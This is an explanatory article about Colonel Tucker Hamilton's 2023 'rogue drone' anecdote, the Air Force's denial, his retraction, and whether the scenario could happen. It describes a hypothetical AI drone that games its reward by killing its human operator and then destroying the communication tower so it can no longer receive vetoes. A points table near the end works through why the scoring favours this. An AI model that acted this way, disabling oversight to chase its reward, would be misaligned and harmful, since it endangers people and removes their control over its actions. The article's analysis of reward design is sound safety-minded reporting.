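# Tucker Hamilton's retraction and the US Air Force's denial of the "rogue drone" simulation

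## The London talk and the report that spread

In the "rogue drone" story, a military drone in a computer simulation kills the person supervising it because that person keeps it from scoring points. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told the story at a defence conference in London in late May 2023. News outlets picked it up on 1 June. By the end of the next day, the Air Force had denied running any such simulation and Hamilton had retracted his account, though he still called the outcome plausible.

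### Hamilton's post

People believed the story largely because of who told it. Hamilton came to artificial intelligence as a test pilot. He began his career flying F-15 fighters and later moved to the F-35, according to *Colonel Tucker "Cinco" Hamilton*, a speaker biography from the conference organiser IDGA. He managed F-35 test flying for the Air Force, the Navy and the Marines, then commanded the F-35 test squadron at Edwards Air Force Base in California.

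He next ran the Air Force's AI Accelerator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a joint unit that began its projects in January 2020. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Airmen and Guardians are Accelerating AI From the Campus of MIT* describes ten research projects and about 140 academics and students, working alongside a dozen full-time service members and four reservists. Some of the service members wrote code. Hamilton told the magazine that only a handful of people truly understood the technology. He also expected AI to work best "teaming with humans", for instance by giving pilots information they could not have picked out alone.

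In July 2022 Hamilton moved to Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The official photograph in King's *96th Operations Group change of command* shows him taking command of the group, which tests munitions on many Air Force aircraft, both in the laboratory and in flight. He held this command and the AI post at the same time, and Eddins's *At Altitude*, an official Air Force interview page, gives him both titles. Eglin was also a centre for work on drones and self-flying aircraft. According to The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was…*, Hamilton was directly involved in Project VENOM, a plan to load autonomous flying software into six F-16 fighters. Pilots would take off and fly to the test area, where the software would take over. Air Force Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* reported that the Air Force planned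 to spend roughly $120 million on the project over five years.

When Hamilton talked about training a drone in simulation, his own people might well have been doing it. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop in an interview that Hamilton was a rare career insider who "really gets it" (*What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled drone*, 2023).

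Hamilton had also warned about AI in 2022, while he still ran the accelerator, in an interview with the defence trade publisher Defence IQ titled *Interview with Director of the Department of the Airforce-Artificial Intelligence*. In the passages that The War Zone quotes, he called AI "very brittle", meaning easy to trick or manipulate, and asked for better ways to see why software makes the decisions it does. He thought AI could transform nations or, badly handled, "be our downfall". Brittleness is a different fault from the one in the London story. A brittle system fails because somebody deceives it or because it meets something its training did not cover, whereas the drone in the story collects its points competently but is rewarded for the wrong things.

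### The summit and the write-up

Hamilton spoke at the Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit, which the Royal Aeronautical Society (RAeS), a professional body for aviation, held at its London headquarters on 23 and 24 May 2023. The event notice, Académie de l'air et de l'espace's *RAeS Future Combat Air and Space Capabilities Summit*, describes it as a meeting about which capabilities Britain and its NATO allies should invest in. He was one of just under 70 speakers, who spoke in two parallel tracks to more than 200 delegates from armed forces, industry, universities and the press.

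Tim Robinson and Stephen Bridgewater, the society's editor in chief and deputy editor, wrote up the two-day summit for the RAeS website. Their report, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* ("the write-up"), appeared on 26 May, according to Sandboxx's *How a false story about the Air Force's 'rogue' AI…*. It is very long and covers the air war over Ukraine, Swedish fighters that keep moving between dispersed bases, a Russian satellite loitering near a commercial one, and late payments to small defence suppliers. It discusses Hamilton in a few paragraphs near the end.

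Those paragraphs appear under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?", a reference to the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. A picture caption raises the question of whether an uncrewed combat aircraft could "turn on its creators". Robinson and Bridgewater remark that the example might have come out of a science fiction thriller, then move straight on, with "On a similar note", to a US officer who writes short fiction about future air operations. They were plainly enjoying themselves, but they do not say in the passage that Hamilton's drone was fictional too.

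### The scenario as told

The story assumes a drone trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The program gains points (the "reward") for some results and loses them for others, and over many rounds the training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the most points. Hamilton does not use the term "reinforcement learning" in the quoted passages, but he talks about gaining and losing points, and Robinson and Bridgewater write that training had "reinforced" the destruction of targets.

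The drone's mission is to suppress enemy air defences by finding and destroying surface-to-air missile (SAM) sites. A human operator makes the final decision on each strike. The drone earns points for destroying sites.

The operator often says yes, and the drone strikes and earns points. But sometimes the drone finds a real site and the operator still says no, so the drone gets no points. The drone then kills the operator, in Hamilton's words "because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective".

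The trainers respond by deducting points for killing the operator. The drone then leaves the operator alone and destroys the communication tower that carries the operator's orders, so a refusal can no longer reach it.

The story gets its force from that second half. Had it ended with the operator's death, a listener could have assumed that somebody forgot an obvious rule. But the trainers do add the rule, and it fails because it penalises only the act they have seen. The drone still scores higher if nobody can refuse it permission to strike. Adding another rule to protect the tower would leave open what the drone might attack next.

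Hamilton drew a broader and vaguer lesson. He told the audience that you can't have a conversation about AI, machine learning or autonomy "if you're not going to talk about ethics and AI". According to the write-up, he had already cautioned against relying too much on AI because it is easy to deceive, so the drone was one illustration in a talk about benefits as well as hazards.

### Whose words

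Robinson and Bridgewater mixed paraphrase with direct quotation. Their paraphrases include the statement that "one simulated test" produced this result, the description of killing SAMs as the drone's "higher mission", and the sentence in which the AI "decided" that the operator was interfering with it.

Hamilton makes much the same claim in the direct quotations, though. He says "We were training it in simulation" and later "We trained the system". He uses the past tense and the first person, and he recounts what the drone did as a series of events. If the two editors quoted him accurately, a loose summary can't explain all the confusion. A listener with no other information would have thought he was describing something that people had built and run.

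In the quotations, Hamilton does not say who "we" were, when the training took place, what software flew the drone or how many times anyone ran the exercise, and he gives no numbers. This lack of detail is normal for an anecdote in a conference talk but a little sparse for a test result.

The most important word is "simulation", which here means a computer model that somebody runs, so that the outcome is observed and not assumed. The write-up includes a good example. Jason Jones of Matrix Games, a small British company, told the same summit about Gamebreaker, a project of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It pairs the professional version of the company's war game with AI and plays thousands or even millions of rounds to find the mix of forces that wins most efficiently, which the people who set it up can't learn without running it.

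In a thought experiment, people describe a situation and reason about what would follow, without running any software, so the conclusion is only as good as their reasoning. A seminar war game is an organised group version, in which participants talk through how a scenario would unfold. Shanahan told DefenseScoop that the military's slang for it is BOGGSAT, for a "bunch of guys and gals sitting around a table", and he treats it as a kind of thought experiment.

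A simulation in which a drone killed its operator would show how a particular program behaved under a particular scoring rule, and other engineers could ask to see both. In a thought experiment or tabletop exercise, the drone kills its operator because someone predicted that it would. That prediction may be good, but it is much more evidence of the judgement of the people who made it than of how any machine behaves.

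### From the write-up to the headlines

Hardly anyone noticed the passage for the first few days. According to Sandboxx, that changed on 31 May, when social media accounts began posting screenshots of it with excited commentary. Much of the commentary left out that the killing had happened in a simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* traced the screenshot in one tweet to the RAeS website.

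News outlets followed on Thursday 1 June. Vice's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test* was the best-known version. It drew tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours, according to the British broadcaster Channel 4, whose fact-checkers compared the main headlines. Insider reported more cautiously that the drone "tried to attack its human operator in a US military simulation". Fox News described a "simulation" in which the drone "kills operator before being told it is bad", and then takes out the "control tower".

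The story changed slightly as it spread. Hamilton's communication tower became a control tower. Vice quoted Hamilton as saying "highly unexpected strategies to achieve its goal", but in the write-up those are the two editors' words. The most consequential addition was that the Air Force had run the test. Vice's opening sentence placed the killing "in a simulated test conducted by the U.S. Air Force", and Slashdot copied the sentence that day under the same headline. The write-up does not describe the Air Force as having run anything. Reporters naturally inferred that it had because Hamilton, an Air Force colonel, had said "we".

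The first stories relied on a few paragraphs of conference reporting, without comment from Hamilton. Vice asked his test wing and the AI Accelerator for comment and got no immediate reply. Defense News, whose report Air Force Times carried, asked the wing for an interview that Thursday and was told he was unavailable. The conference write-up, published six days before Vice's story, had already quoted Hamilton making the central claim that a drone killed its operator in simulation.

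Timing helped the report spread. Air Force Times noted that technology executives and engineers had just signed an open letter warning that AI could wipe out humanity. Paul Scharre, who writes on military AI and directs studies at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told DefenseScoop that a year earlier the remarks might have interested only "a few niche communities".

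Neither Hamilton nor any of these outlets alleged a real death. All three headlines included "simulation" or "simulated", and Channel 4 stressed that there had never been any suggestion that the operator or the tower existed. Social media posts often left out that qualification. At 8:37 that evening, according to the log in its article, Vice put quotation marks around "Kills" in the headline and added details to make clear that no actual person had died. But the earlier headline was already circulating as an image, which Vice's edit could not change. Lead Stories' *AI Drone Did NOT Kill Human Operator In Air Force Simulation* (2023) found it, without the quotation marks, in an Instagram post from 2 June that was still up four days later.

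## What the Air Force denied and what Hamilton withdrew

Vice changed its headline twice more overnight, according to the log at the foot of its article: at 12:55 a.m. on 2 June because the Air Force had denied running the simulation, and at 7:30 a.m. because the RAeS had told Vice that Hamilton "misspoke". So the Air Force denied the story some hours before Hamilton publicly withdrew it, which affects how much weight each statement deserves as evidence.

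### Thursday night and Friday

The Air Force first gave its denial to Insider. Davis's *An AI-Powered Drone Tried to Attack Its Human Operator in a US…* quotes Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson at the Pentagon, as saying that the Department of the Air Force "has not conducted any such AI-drone simulations". She added that people appeared to have taken Hamilton's remarks "out of context" and that he had meant them as "anecdotal". The RAeS did not immediately reply to Insider's request for comment.

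Stefanek probably answered between Vice's edit of 8:37 on Thursday evening, which did not mention a denial, and the one at 12:55. She had certainly answered by 1:28 a.m. Washington time. At that minute a Twitter user wrote a corrective note quoting her statement to Insider, which Birdwatch Archive (2023), a collection of such notes, preserves. (The note did little good at first. Twitter shows a note widely only once enough users rate it helpful, which took another 14 hours, and it lost that rating six and a half hours later.)

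Before Hamilton's retraction, the RAeS told Vice that he had described a "simulated test" in which the drone got points for killing simulated targets, not a live test. This was presumably meant to reassure, but it also meant that the talk's host had confirmed the central claim, that someone had run a simulation.

Hamilton contacted AEROSPACE, the society's magazine, on Friday, according to Aviacionline's *USAF official denies that AI-controlled drone has turned against its human operator* (2023). The society added a note to the write-up ("the update") and tweeted the link with the word "UPDATED". Lead Stories reported that Robinson, the magazine's editor, also publicised the correction on Twitter. Channel 4 places all this on Friday morning, which fits Vice's log if its times are in New York time, since 7:30 a.m. in New York is 12:30 p.m. in London.

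Stefanek then gave a fuller statement. As printed in Air Force Times, it is dated 2 June and includes a sentence that Insider did not have: "This was a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation." Navy Times, a sister title, posted the same story at 11:41 a.m. Washington time, about four hours after Vice's last edit, and revised it that evening.

### The versions side by side

The longest version of the denial has three sentences. One denies that the simulation took place and affirms the Air Force's commitment to ethical AI, one calls the scenario a "thought experiment", and one says Hamilton's comments were taken "out of context" and meant to be "anecdotal". Fox News' *Air Force pushes back on claim that military AI drone sim killed…* quotes only two of these sentences, the same two as Insider. War News Updates' *U.S. Air Force Pushes Back On Reports That A Military AI Drone…* (2023),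 a blog repost of the Fox story, dates the pushback to Friday. Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report 'Anecdotal'* also quotes the shorter version, alongside Hamilton's retraction.

| Outlet | When | "Out of context", "anecdotal" | "Hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider (Davis) | By 1:28 a.m. Washington time, 2 June | Yes | No |
| Fox News | 2 June | Yes | No |
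| Defense One | After the update | Yes | No |
| The War Zone, own statement | After the update | No | Yes |
| Air Force Times | Statement of 2 June | Yes | Yes |
| Vice, own statement | Undated | Yes | Yes |
| Full Fact | Added by 5 June | Yes | Yes |

As far as they can be dated, the versions of the denial with "thought experiment" all follow Hamilton's clarification. The clearest case is The War Zone, which first quoted Insider's version, then reported Hamilton's retraction and wrote that Stefanek had "now also" given it a statement that included the new sentence. A Guardian report that The Irish Times carried before the retraction has only the shorter denial. Vice is the one possible exception, because it does not say when Stefanek sent it the longer text. If she sent it in time for the 12:55 edit, the Air Force used the phrase first. But Vice was probably relying on Insider at that point,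 since its article credits the original denial to Insider.

The order matters because two matching statements are stronger evidence if neither is based on the other. Stefanek denied the simulation before Hamilton had said anything in public, so the Air Force and Hamilton appear to be independent sources on that point, though her office may have phoned him first. The explanation that he had been describing a thought experiment seems to have come from Hamilton. It is good evidence of what he said he meant, and Stefanek's repetition of it adds little.

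### What Hamilton took back

The update is a single paragraph, which Sandboxx reprints in full. Like the write-up, it mixes paraphrase with direct quotation, and some of its most important claims are in the paraphrase.

The update begins with Hamilton's admission that he "mis-spoke". That word can cover anything from a slip of the tongue to a story that was never true, and Hamilton does not say which words were wrong. A slip seems unlikely, because no single wrong word could turn a hypothetical into the two rounds of training he recounted. More probably, he told an imagined case in the past tense and didn't make clear that it was imagined. He does not claim in the update that the editors misquoted him.

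According to the update, the "rogue AI drone simulation" was instead a hypothetical thought experiment "from outside the military". The update names no person, company or publication as the source, and Full Fact could not find out where the thought experiment originated. If outsiders devised it, Hamilton was retelling someone else's example in the first person when he said "we" in the original story.

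According to the paraphrase, the thought experiment was based on "plausible scenarios and likely outcomes". "Likely" is a stronger claim than "plausible", the word Hamilton is quoted as using. The paraphrase contrasts the thought experiment with "an actual USAF real-world simulation", a muddled phrase that presumably means a simulation somebody ran.

In his first direct quotation, Hamilton withdraws the claim that the experiment took place but keeps its conclusion. "We've never run that experiment," he says, adding that the Air Force would not need to run it "in order to realise that this is a plausible outcome". Stratton and Kehrt, reporting for the military news site The War Horse later in 2023, noted that his comments did not rule the scenario out. His view that reasoning alone was enough is slightly odd for a chief of testing. Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer who studies military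 AI at Georgetown University, told DefenseScoop that her first reaction to the original story was "this is why we test and why we test in a simulation".

The broadest clause is that the Air Force "has not tested any weaponised AI in this way (real or simulated)". Without the words in brackets, a reader could suppose that the Air Force had tried the exercise with hardware on a test range. But this clause, too, is a paraphrase, and how much it rules out depends heavily on what "in this way" means.

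Hamilton ends by citing the hypothetical as a reason the Air Force "is committed to the ethical development of AI". Stefanek had told Insider that the department "remains committed to ethical and responsible use of AI technology". The press office may have helped Hamilton with the similar wording, or the phrasing may be common in the Air Force.

### Whose mistake it was

Stefanek and Hamilton agree that the Air Force ran no such simulation, but they disagree about what went wrong. Stefanek described Hamilton's remarks as "taken out of context," which puts the blame on the people who repeated them. Hamilton said he "mis-spoke," conceding that the remarks themselves were wrong.

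Stefanek was partly right, because reporters added the claim that the Air Force had run the test, which was not in the write-up. But taking a remark out of context normally means leaving out surrounding words that would have changed its meaning, and neither she nor Hamilton has produced any such words. The RAeS, which had as much context as anybody outside the Air Force, told Vice that Hamilton had described a simulated test. Calling the remark "anecdotal" does not support the complaint either, because an anecdote is usually a short account of something that happened.

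Her first statement does hedge. She said it "appears" that the comments were taken out of context, which reads like an inference by someone who had not yet got the full story from Hamilton. The hedge was reasonable on Thursday night. It is harder to defend in her statement to Full Fact, which still says "out of context" right after the sentence calling the story a thought experiment.

Some coverage blurred the two accounts. The BBC's *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test* attributed "mis-spoke" to the Air Force, but none of the versions of Stefanek's statement above contains the word. Gizmodo's *The Killer AI That Wasn't* said Hamilton went on a "retraction tour" of news outlets, but he appears to have retracted once, to the society's magazine, and everyone else copied it. Gizmodo's quotations match those in the magazine's update, and it took them from The Guardian. Hamilton's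 test wing had said that he was unavailable, and DefenseScoop later asked for an interview without getting one.

### How far the denial reaches

Stefanek spoke for the Department of the Air Force, which consists of the Air Force and the Space Force. The Army, the Navy, the Marine Corps and DARPA are in other parts of the Defense Department. Air Force Times, citing the Government Accountability Office, a federal auditor, reported that the Defense Department had more than 685 AI projects and that the Air and Space Forces were responsible for at least 80 of them. If those counts are comparable, the denial covers roughly one project in nine.

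Stefanek's sentence leaves out some work that was quite close to Hamilton's subject. As Davis noted in the Insider story, an AI-operated F-16 beat a human opponent in five simulated dogfights at a 2020 DARPA competition. If an AI in a DARPA simulation had attacked its own side, Stefanek's sentence could still have been true.

The word "conducted" is harder to apply to contractors. If a company runs a simulation on its own computers with Air Force money, one could argue either way about whether the department has conducted it. The AI Accelerator at MIT, where Hamilton had worked until the year before, would raise the same difficulty because it put service members and academics on the same projects. Full Fact said it could not verify what the Air Force "or other organisations it works with" might have run. The words "from outside the military" do not settle the matter, because they tell us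 where a thought experiment originated but not whether anyone outside ever turned it into software.

Stefanek's phrase "any such" is also ambiguous. Read broadly, it would mean that the Air Force had never simulated an AI-controlled drone. She can hardly have meant that, because Eglin was using XQ-58A Valkyrie drones in test programmes that included AI-driven autonomy, according to The War Zone, and the Air Force was about to load self-flying software into F-16s. A narrow reading would rule out only a simulation in which the drone attacked its operator, so the Air Force could still have run the same exercise without the drone misbehaving.

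The most natural reading lies in between, especially given Hamilton's words "never run that experiment". On that reading, the Air Force had not tested an armed AI drone that earned points for targets and needed a person's permission to strike, so it would have had no evidence from such a test, reassuring or alarming.

The denial covers what the department had done by June 2023, and the Air Force has since gone much further with armed drones. The OECD's *US Air Force Tests AI-Enabled Drone in Live Missile Launch* (2026) describes a test in California with the defence company Anduril. An AI-enabled YFQ-44A drone located and targeted a digital threat by itself, then launched an AIM-120 missile. A person supervised the launch and controlled the decision to fire. The test does not contradict Stefanek or Hamilton, but their statements are not a reliable description of what the Air Force tests now.

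The War Zone questioned how much Stefanek's headquarters press office would know about "a relatively obscure test at Eglin", which might have been run only in software. It had asked the test wing but had not yet heard back. This was a fair objection to the denial on Thursday night, but Hamilton's retraction resolves most of it, because he commanded the operations group at Eglin and was the only known source for the story.

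After that, anyone who still believed in the simulation had to suppose that both Stefanek and Hamilton were giving false accounts. Gizmodo called it "frighteningly possible" that the government was hiding something, but admitted that there was no evidence for it. Channel 4 had no internal documents or third-party checks, but it judged the two statements together to be "strong evidence" that the simulation never took place. PolitiFact's check of 5 June, *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed…* (Tuquero, 2023), rated the viral claim false based on the same two statements. Stefanek had not replied to PolitiFact's enquiry. Channel 4's judgement seems about right. The statements are not independent proof, but the only evidence for the simulation is a story that Hamilton has withdrawn.

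### How people judged the response

The Air Force first denied the story within hours of it taking off. Shanahan, the retired general, told DefenseScoop in mid-June that the speed of the retractions had been "helpful", but he still thought "the damage was done". He said some people do not trust the American military with AI, and the original story had confirmed their worst fears. Even after a retraction convinced them that it hadn't happened, they still thought it could have.

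Shanahan's main complaint was that the Air Force did very little next. He called the affair a "lost opportunity" to explain how the military tests AI and why he thought such a thing would not happen. He wanted the service to let Hamilton speak to 20 defence reporters, though he did not expect it to. He also felt sorry for Hamilton, who he thought had unfairly "absorbed shots from all quarters" for raising a safety problem that it was his job to think about. Probasco likewise wanted officials to use the story to discuss how these systems go wrong and what engineers do about it. She worried that the way the story had spread would make it harder for the Pentagon to show that it was proceeding cautiously.

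Paul Scharre, a military AI specialist, said the Defense Department's instinct is often "to kind of put up this defensive shield and not engage", which he did not find helpful. He was more forgiving in this case, because there had been no disaster and a colonel trying to make a point about AI safety had put it imprecisely.

The Pentagon tried once to present the story in a favorable light. Michael Horowitz, who directed its emerging capabilities policy office, sent DefenseScoop a statement calling the thought experiment "an example of DOD taking safety seriously", since it meant thinking through hazards "even before a simulation". According to the update, however, the thought experiment came from outside the military, so the department can't claim much credit for inventing it, although Horowitz could fairly credit Hamilton with taking it up.

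DefenseScoop also asked the Air Force for more detail about what had happened and an interview with Hamilton. A spokesperson replied that the service had "quickly clarified" his statement "immediately after inaccurate reporting occurred", and would look for opportunities to share information about AI when it became available. The spokesperson did not mention that Hamilton had said the mistake was his.

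## Simulation, war game or thought experiment

Hamilton might have been describing a real training run in which software learned to attack its operator, a demonstration he had seen with the attack written into it, or a seminar war game he had taken part in. Or he might have been repeating an example he had read or heard somewhere, as he now says. There is little evidence about the talk itself. The main news reports relied on the write-up, and none cites a recording or a transcript. Vice also mentions a podcast about the summit, but its hosts, Robinson and Bridgewater, also wrote the write-up.

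### A trained agent

Hamilton's own words fit a real training run best. He said "we were training it in simulation", and the story's two rounds follow engineers' usual practice of running a program, seeing it do something bad, changing the scoring and running it again. The surrounding remarks also made the story sound real. Robinson and Bridgewater introduce Hamilton with two actual projects: Auto-GCAS, which takes control of an F-16 to stop it hitting the ground (pilots resisted it for that reason, he noted), and robot F-16s that can dogfight. The drone comes next, and nothing in the passage marks it as a different kind of example.

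Such a training run would not have been unusual. The Air Force first flew an XQ-58A Valkyrie drone under AI control on 25 July 2023, two months after the talk, according to the show notes of Behind the Wings, an aviation museum's podcast. Somebody had presumably been training that software in simulation during the spring, but that does not mean anyone had given it simulated weapons or an operator it could kill.

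Nobody has filled in the details that Hamilton left out. The War Zone could not tell whether the test took place entirely in software or mixed software with real equipment, and Gizmodo wondered whether the program belonged to the government. Hamilton's retraction did not settle either point, and no engineer, contractor or document has turned up to support his original version. This silence is weak evidence that the test never happened, because people in this line of work are used to keeping quiet. Still, the story went around the world, and anyone who had been part of Hamilton's "we" had a good reason to mention it to a reporter.

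Forever Wars' *The Three Laws of Robotics Will Be Violated Like All Other Laws*, a newsletter post from 2 June, has Hamilton talking about a "simulated test he saw", which accidentally seems to make him an eyewitness. The write-up says that "one simulated test saw an AI-enabled drone tasked with" the mission, where "saw" only introduces the event. Hamilton does not say in any of the quotations that he watched the test.

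The fact-checkers reached similar conclusions with different degrees of confidence:

| Fact-checker | What it concluded |
|---|---|
| Full Fact | It could not verify exactly what simulations the Air Force or its partners had run, but there was "no evidence that the incident occurred as originally described" |
| Channel 4 | There was no evidence that the simulation took place, and "strong evidence" that it did not |
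| PolitiFact (Tuquero) | "False", for the viral story of a drone that attacked its operator and then the tower |
| Lead Stories | "No, that's not true", for the claim that a drone killed its operator in an Air Force simulated test |

All four rest on the same two statements, Hamilton's and Stefanek's, so they are not separate investigations. PolitiFact's one-word rating therefore sounds firmer than Full Fact's verdict but has no more evidence behind it. Tuquero was checking a claim from a fairly sensational Instagram video, in which a man identified as the YouTuber Philip DeFranco described the simulations. According to the post, one drone in training "had a mind of its own".

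The War Zone questioned how much Stefanek's office would know about a test at Eglin. Hamilton's post there largely resolves that doubt, because he was well placed to know of one. He was much less able to vouch for every contractor or laboratory that worked with the Air Force. But if the test happened without his knowledge, he could not have been describing it in London, and his talk would be no evidence for it.

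That addresses what Hamilton knew but does not show that he was being candid. A serving colonel who had just embarrassed the Air Force had obvious reasons to agree with its press office. But he kept insisting that the outcome was plausible, which was the most awkward part of the story for the Air Force. An officer reciting a prepared line would probably have dropped that claim.

Two other arguments that the simulation never ran are weaker than they look. Forever Wars reasoned that the Air Force could not hide the death of a service member or contractor for long. That is true, but nobody had alleged a death, and a bad simulation result would be much easier to hide. Shanahan, the retired general, told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons "would have caught anything like this". That process, under Directive 3000.09, governs how the department develops and fields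 such weapons. Early simulations are meant to reveal a drone's misbehavior, so the existence of a later review is weak evidence that none occurred.

### A scripted simulation

A simulation can also be scripted. The software really runs, but the drone turns on its operator because a programmer instructed it to do so at that point. This shows what the failure would look like, but not whether a trained drone would behave that way. A scripted simulation provides about as much evidence as a thought experiment, but it is much more vivid, and someone who watched it might easily describe the result as something "the system" did.

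This would explain how Hamilton could have used the word "simulation" honestly. It would also explain why the story is so neat, since a designer with a lesson to teach would naturally include the failed fix as well as the original fault. And it would explain why the simulated world contained an operator and a tower that the drone could attack, which a simulator built only for finding missile sites might well leave out.

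The points in Hamilton's story are harder to explain if the drone was scripted, because a scripted drone needs neither a score nor retraining, and the whole story is about scoring. His retraction is also hard to reconcile with a script. He said that "we've never run that experiment", and the update rules out simulated tests as well as real ones, so a scripted run by the Air Force would contradict it nearly as badly as a trained one. A company or university could have staged the demonstration, which would fit the words "from outside the military", but then Hamilton would have been calling running software a thought experiment.

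There is no direct evidence for a script. The closest published evidence is a correction by the software developer Simon Willison (2023), who quoted the write-up on his blog on 1 June and later added that the story was a thought experiment "intentionally designed to illustrate how these things could go wrong". That is a reasonable guess about why someone would invent such a case, but neither Hamilton nor Stefanek mentioned a designer's intentions, and Willison was not suggesting that any software had run. Full Fact notes that several experts in defence and AI had told the BBC they were "very sceptical" of the first reports. Their scepticism counts against the claim that a drone learned to kill its operator, but it does not make a script more likely than a conversation.

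### A seminar war game

When Shanahan first heard about Hamilton's remarks, he assumed that Hamilton meant a seminar war game. The guess is attractive because it would explain why Hamilton said "we". Players in a war game speak about their moves as things that happened. One player might announce that the drone has killed its operator, the others might deduct points, and the first player might then have the drone attack the tower. Someone who was there might well say afterwards that "we trained the system" and "it killed the operator", even though nobody had run any software. Stefanek's denial would also be accurate.

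"Training it in simulation" is an odd way to describe a discussion, though people do sometimes call war games simulations. The scenario's origin is a bigger problem for the war game explanation. If Hamilton took part in a game that came from outside the military, a think tank, university or company must have held it with him as a guest. That is quite possible, since officers often attend such events. But he didn't say on 2 June that he had been describing a war game, though that would have been easy and less embarrassing than saying he "mis-spoke".

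Shanahan does not appear to have had any inside information. He was only telling DefenseScoop about his first impression.

The statement from Horowitz, the Pentagon official, appears to give some support to the idea of a war game. It credits the Defense Department with "thinking through hypothetical safety issues now", as if the department's own people had held the discussion. If he knew of such an exercise, that would contradict the update.

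Horowitz, however, was replying by email to an interview request, and he probably relied on Stefanek's public statements, in which she did not say where the thought experiment came from.

### A thought experiment from outside

The remaining possibility is that the story was a thought experiment, as Hamilton himself said. That explains why it has no date, program or numbers, and it is consistent with everything Stefanek said. An invented case would also have suited the summit. Robinson and Bridgewater follow their account of Hamilton with one of Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Brown, who was there to present "Stories from the Future", a series that uses fiction about air and space power to raise questions for decision-makers.

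Hamilton's delivery also fits a thought experiment. He asks "So what did it do?" and answers himself, and in the second round he slips into the present tense: "So what does it start doing? It starts destroying the communication tower". Lecturers often present made-up examples this way, but people also tell true stories like this, so his delivery is weak evidence at best.

Hamilton's use of the first person remains the main difficulty with the thought experiment explanation. Someone retelling another person's hypothetical would more naturally start with "imagine you're training a drone". Perhaps Hamilton did, and the editors left it out, but he has not said so. More likely he adopted the example as his own while telling it, as speakers often do.

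Nobody has identified the outsider. Full Fact could not, and the experts who spoke to DefenseScoop about two weeks after the retraction did not name a source. The claim of an outside origin also has little support. It appears in the update's paraphrase of Hamilton and, in the same wording, in an email from the RAeS to Vice, but not in any of Stefanek's statements. Full Fact nevertheless attributes the claim to the Air Force in its verdict, and says that the thought experiment was "conducted" outside the military, which makes it sound more like an organised event than the update does.

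Vice pointed to two similar ideas, without claiming that Hamilton had taken his story from either. One is the "paperclip maximiser", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2003. In it, a very powerful AI whose only task is to make paperclips seeks ever more resources and removes anyone who gets in its way. The other is a paper, co-written by a researcher affiliated with Google DeepMind, which concluded that catastrophe was "likely" if a rogue AI found unintended strategies for reaching its goal, such as eliminating potential threats. Both involve a machine that removes whoever obstructs it, but neither, in Vice's summaries, includes the missile sites, the operator's veto or the communication tower. Someone adapted the general idea to air combat, and it could have been an outside researcher, a contractor, one of Hamilton's former colleagues at MIT or Hamilton himself.

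A thought experiment is still the most likely of the four explanations. It requires only that Hamilton described it carelessly, whereas a real training run would require both his retraction and the Air Force's denial to be false, and everyone involved to have stayed silent. A war game is the second most likely. The difference between a thought experiment and a war game matters less than it might seem, because in both cases people predicted what the drone would do and no machine did it.

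### What Hamilton has said since

Hamilton has given several interviews since June 2023, but their published descriptions do not mention the London talk. The earliest with a firm date is a conversation of more than 70 minutes with the Air Force's own Airman Magazine, which Eddins posted on 30 January 2024. In the introduction, Eddins complains that the media often portray AIs as replicas of humans that "violently express their angst against their creators". This closely resembles the rogue drone story, but he does not mention the drone there. The magazine used an AI app to write the summary of Hamilton's views, which covers collaboration, training the workforce and ethical development.

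The show notes for the podcast Behind the Wings are more relevant. Their list of takeaways begins with a "Hollywood Bias" that makes AI seem scarier than it is, and describes AI as software that has to follow "very narrow rules that humans establish". This can be consistent with the London story, because the drone in that scenario also follows its trainers' rules, and the trouble comes from what those rules reward. The notes are the podcast's summary, however, and may not be Hamilton's wording.

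After he retired from the Air Force, Hamilton discussed people and autonomous systems with the economist Marco Annunziata. The episode's description refers to "justified confidence in AI adoption" and to ethics on the battlefield, but it also leaves out the London talk. The publisher's page for Hamilton's *Unlocking the Last 20%*, published on 24 March 2026, describes a self-improvement book about discipline, balance and resilience. The page includes his work on autonomous aircraft among the experiences he draws on, but does not mention the talk or the retraction.

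The most promising lead is an episode of the aviation podcast 10 Percent True, in which Hamilton also talks about the book. The episode listing (Davies, *Cinco Hamilton*) includes a chapter called "Thought Exercise Presentation", which starts at 22 minutes 25 seconds and lasts nearly eight minutes. The title does not establish that Hamilton retold the London story. The next chapter is called "How Do You Ensure the AI Drone Doesn't Hit the Bus?", so the exercise may well have been about bystanders near a target rather than a rogue drone.

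## Could it happen?

In his retraction, Hamilton still claimed that nobody needs to run the experiment to see that the outcome is "plausible". That depends partly on whether the scoring in his story would favour a drone that killed its operator, which simple arithmetic can settle. It is harder to say whether training would produce such a drone, because that would depend on how engineers built the drone and the simulation.

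### The arithmetic

The numbers in this example are invented. A drone faces ten SAM sites worth 10 points each. The operator allows seven strikes and forbids three. If the drone kills the operator or destroys the communication tower, it can strike any target.

A drone that obeys the operator's three refusals earns 70 points, and one that kills the operator at the start and destroys all ten sites earns 100. The trainers notice and deduct 50 points for killing the operator, so that drone now earns 50 and obeying scores higher. But a drone that destroys the communication tower instead never receives the refusals, avoids the deduction and still earns 100.

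| What the drone does | Points for every site destroyed | With 50 deducted for killing the operator | Deduction kept, points only for authorised strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Kills the operator | 100 | 50 | 20 at most |
| Destroys the tower | 100 | 100 | 70 at most |

The deduction does not always protect even the operator. Killing the operator gains the drone 10 points for every strike the operator would have forbidden. If the operator forbids five strikes, obeying and killing both earn 50 points. If the operator forbids six, obeying earns 40 and killing still earns 50, so a cautious operator is in more danger than a permissive one.

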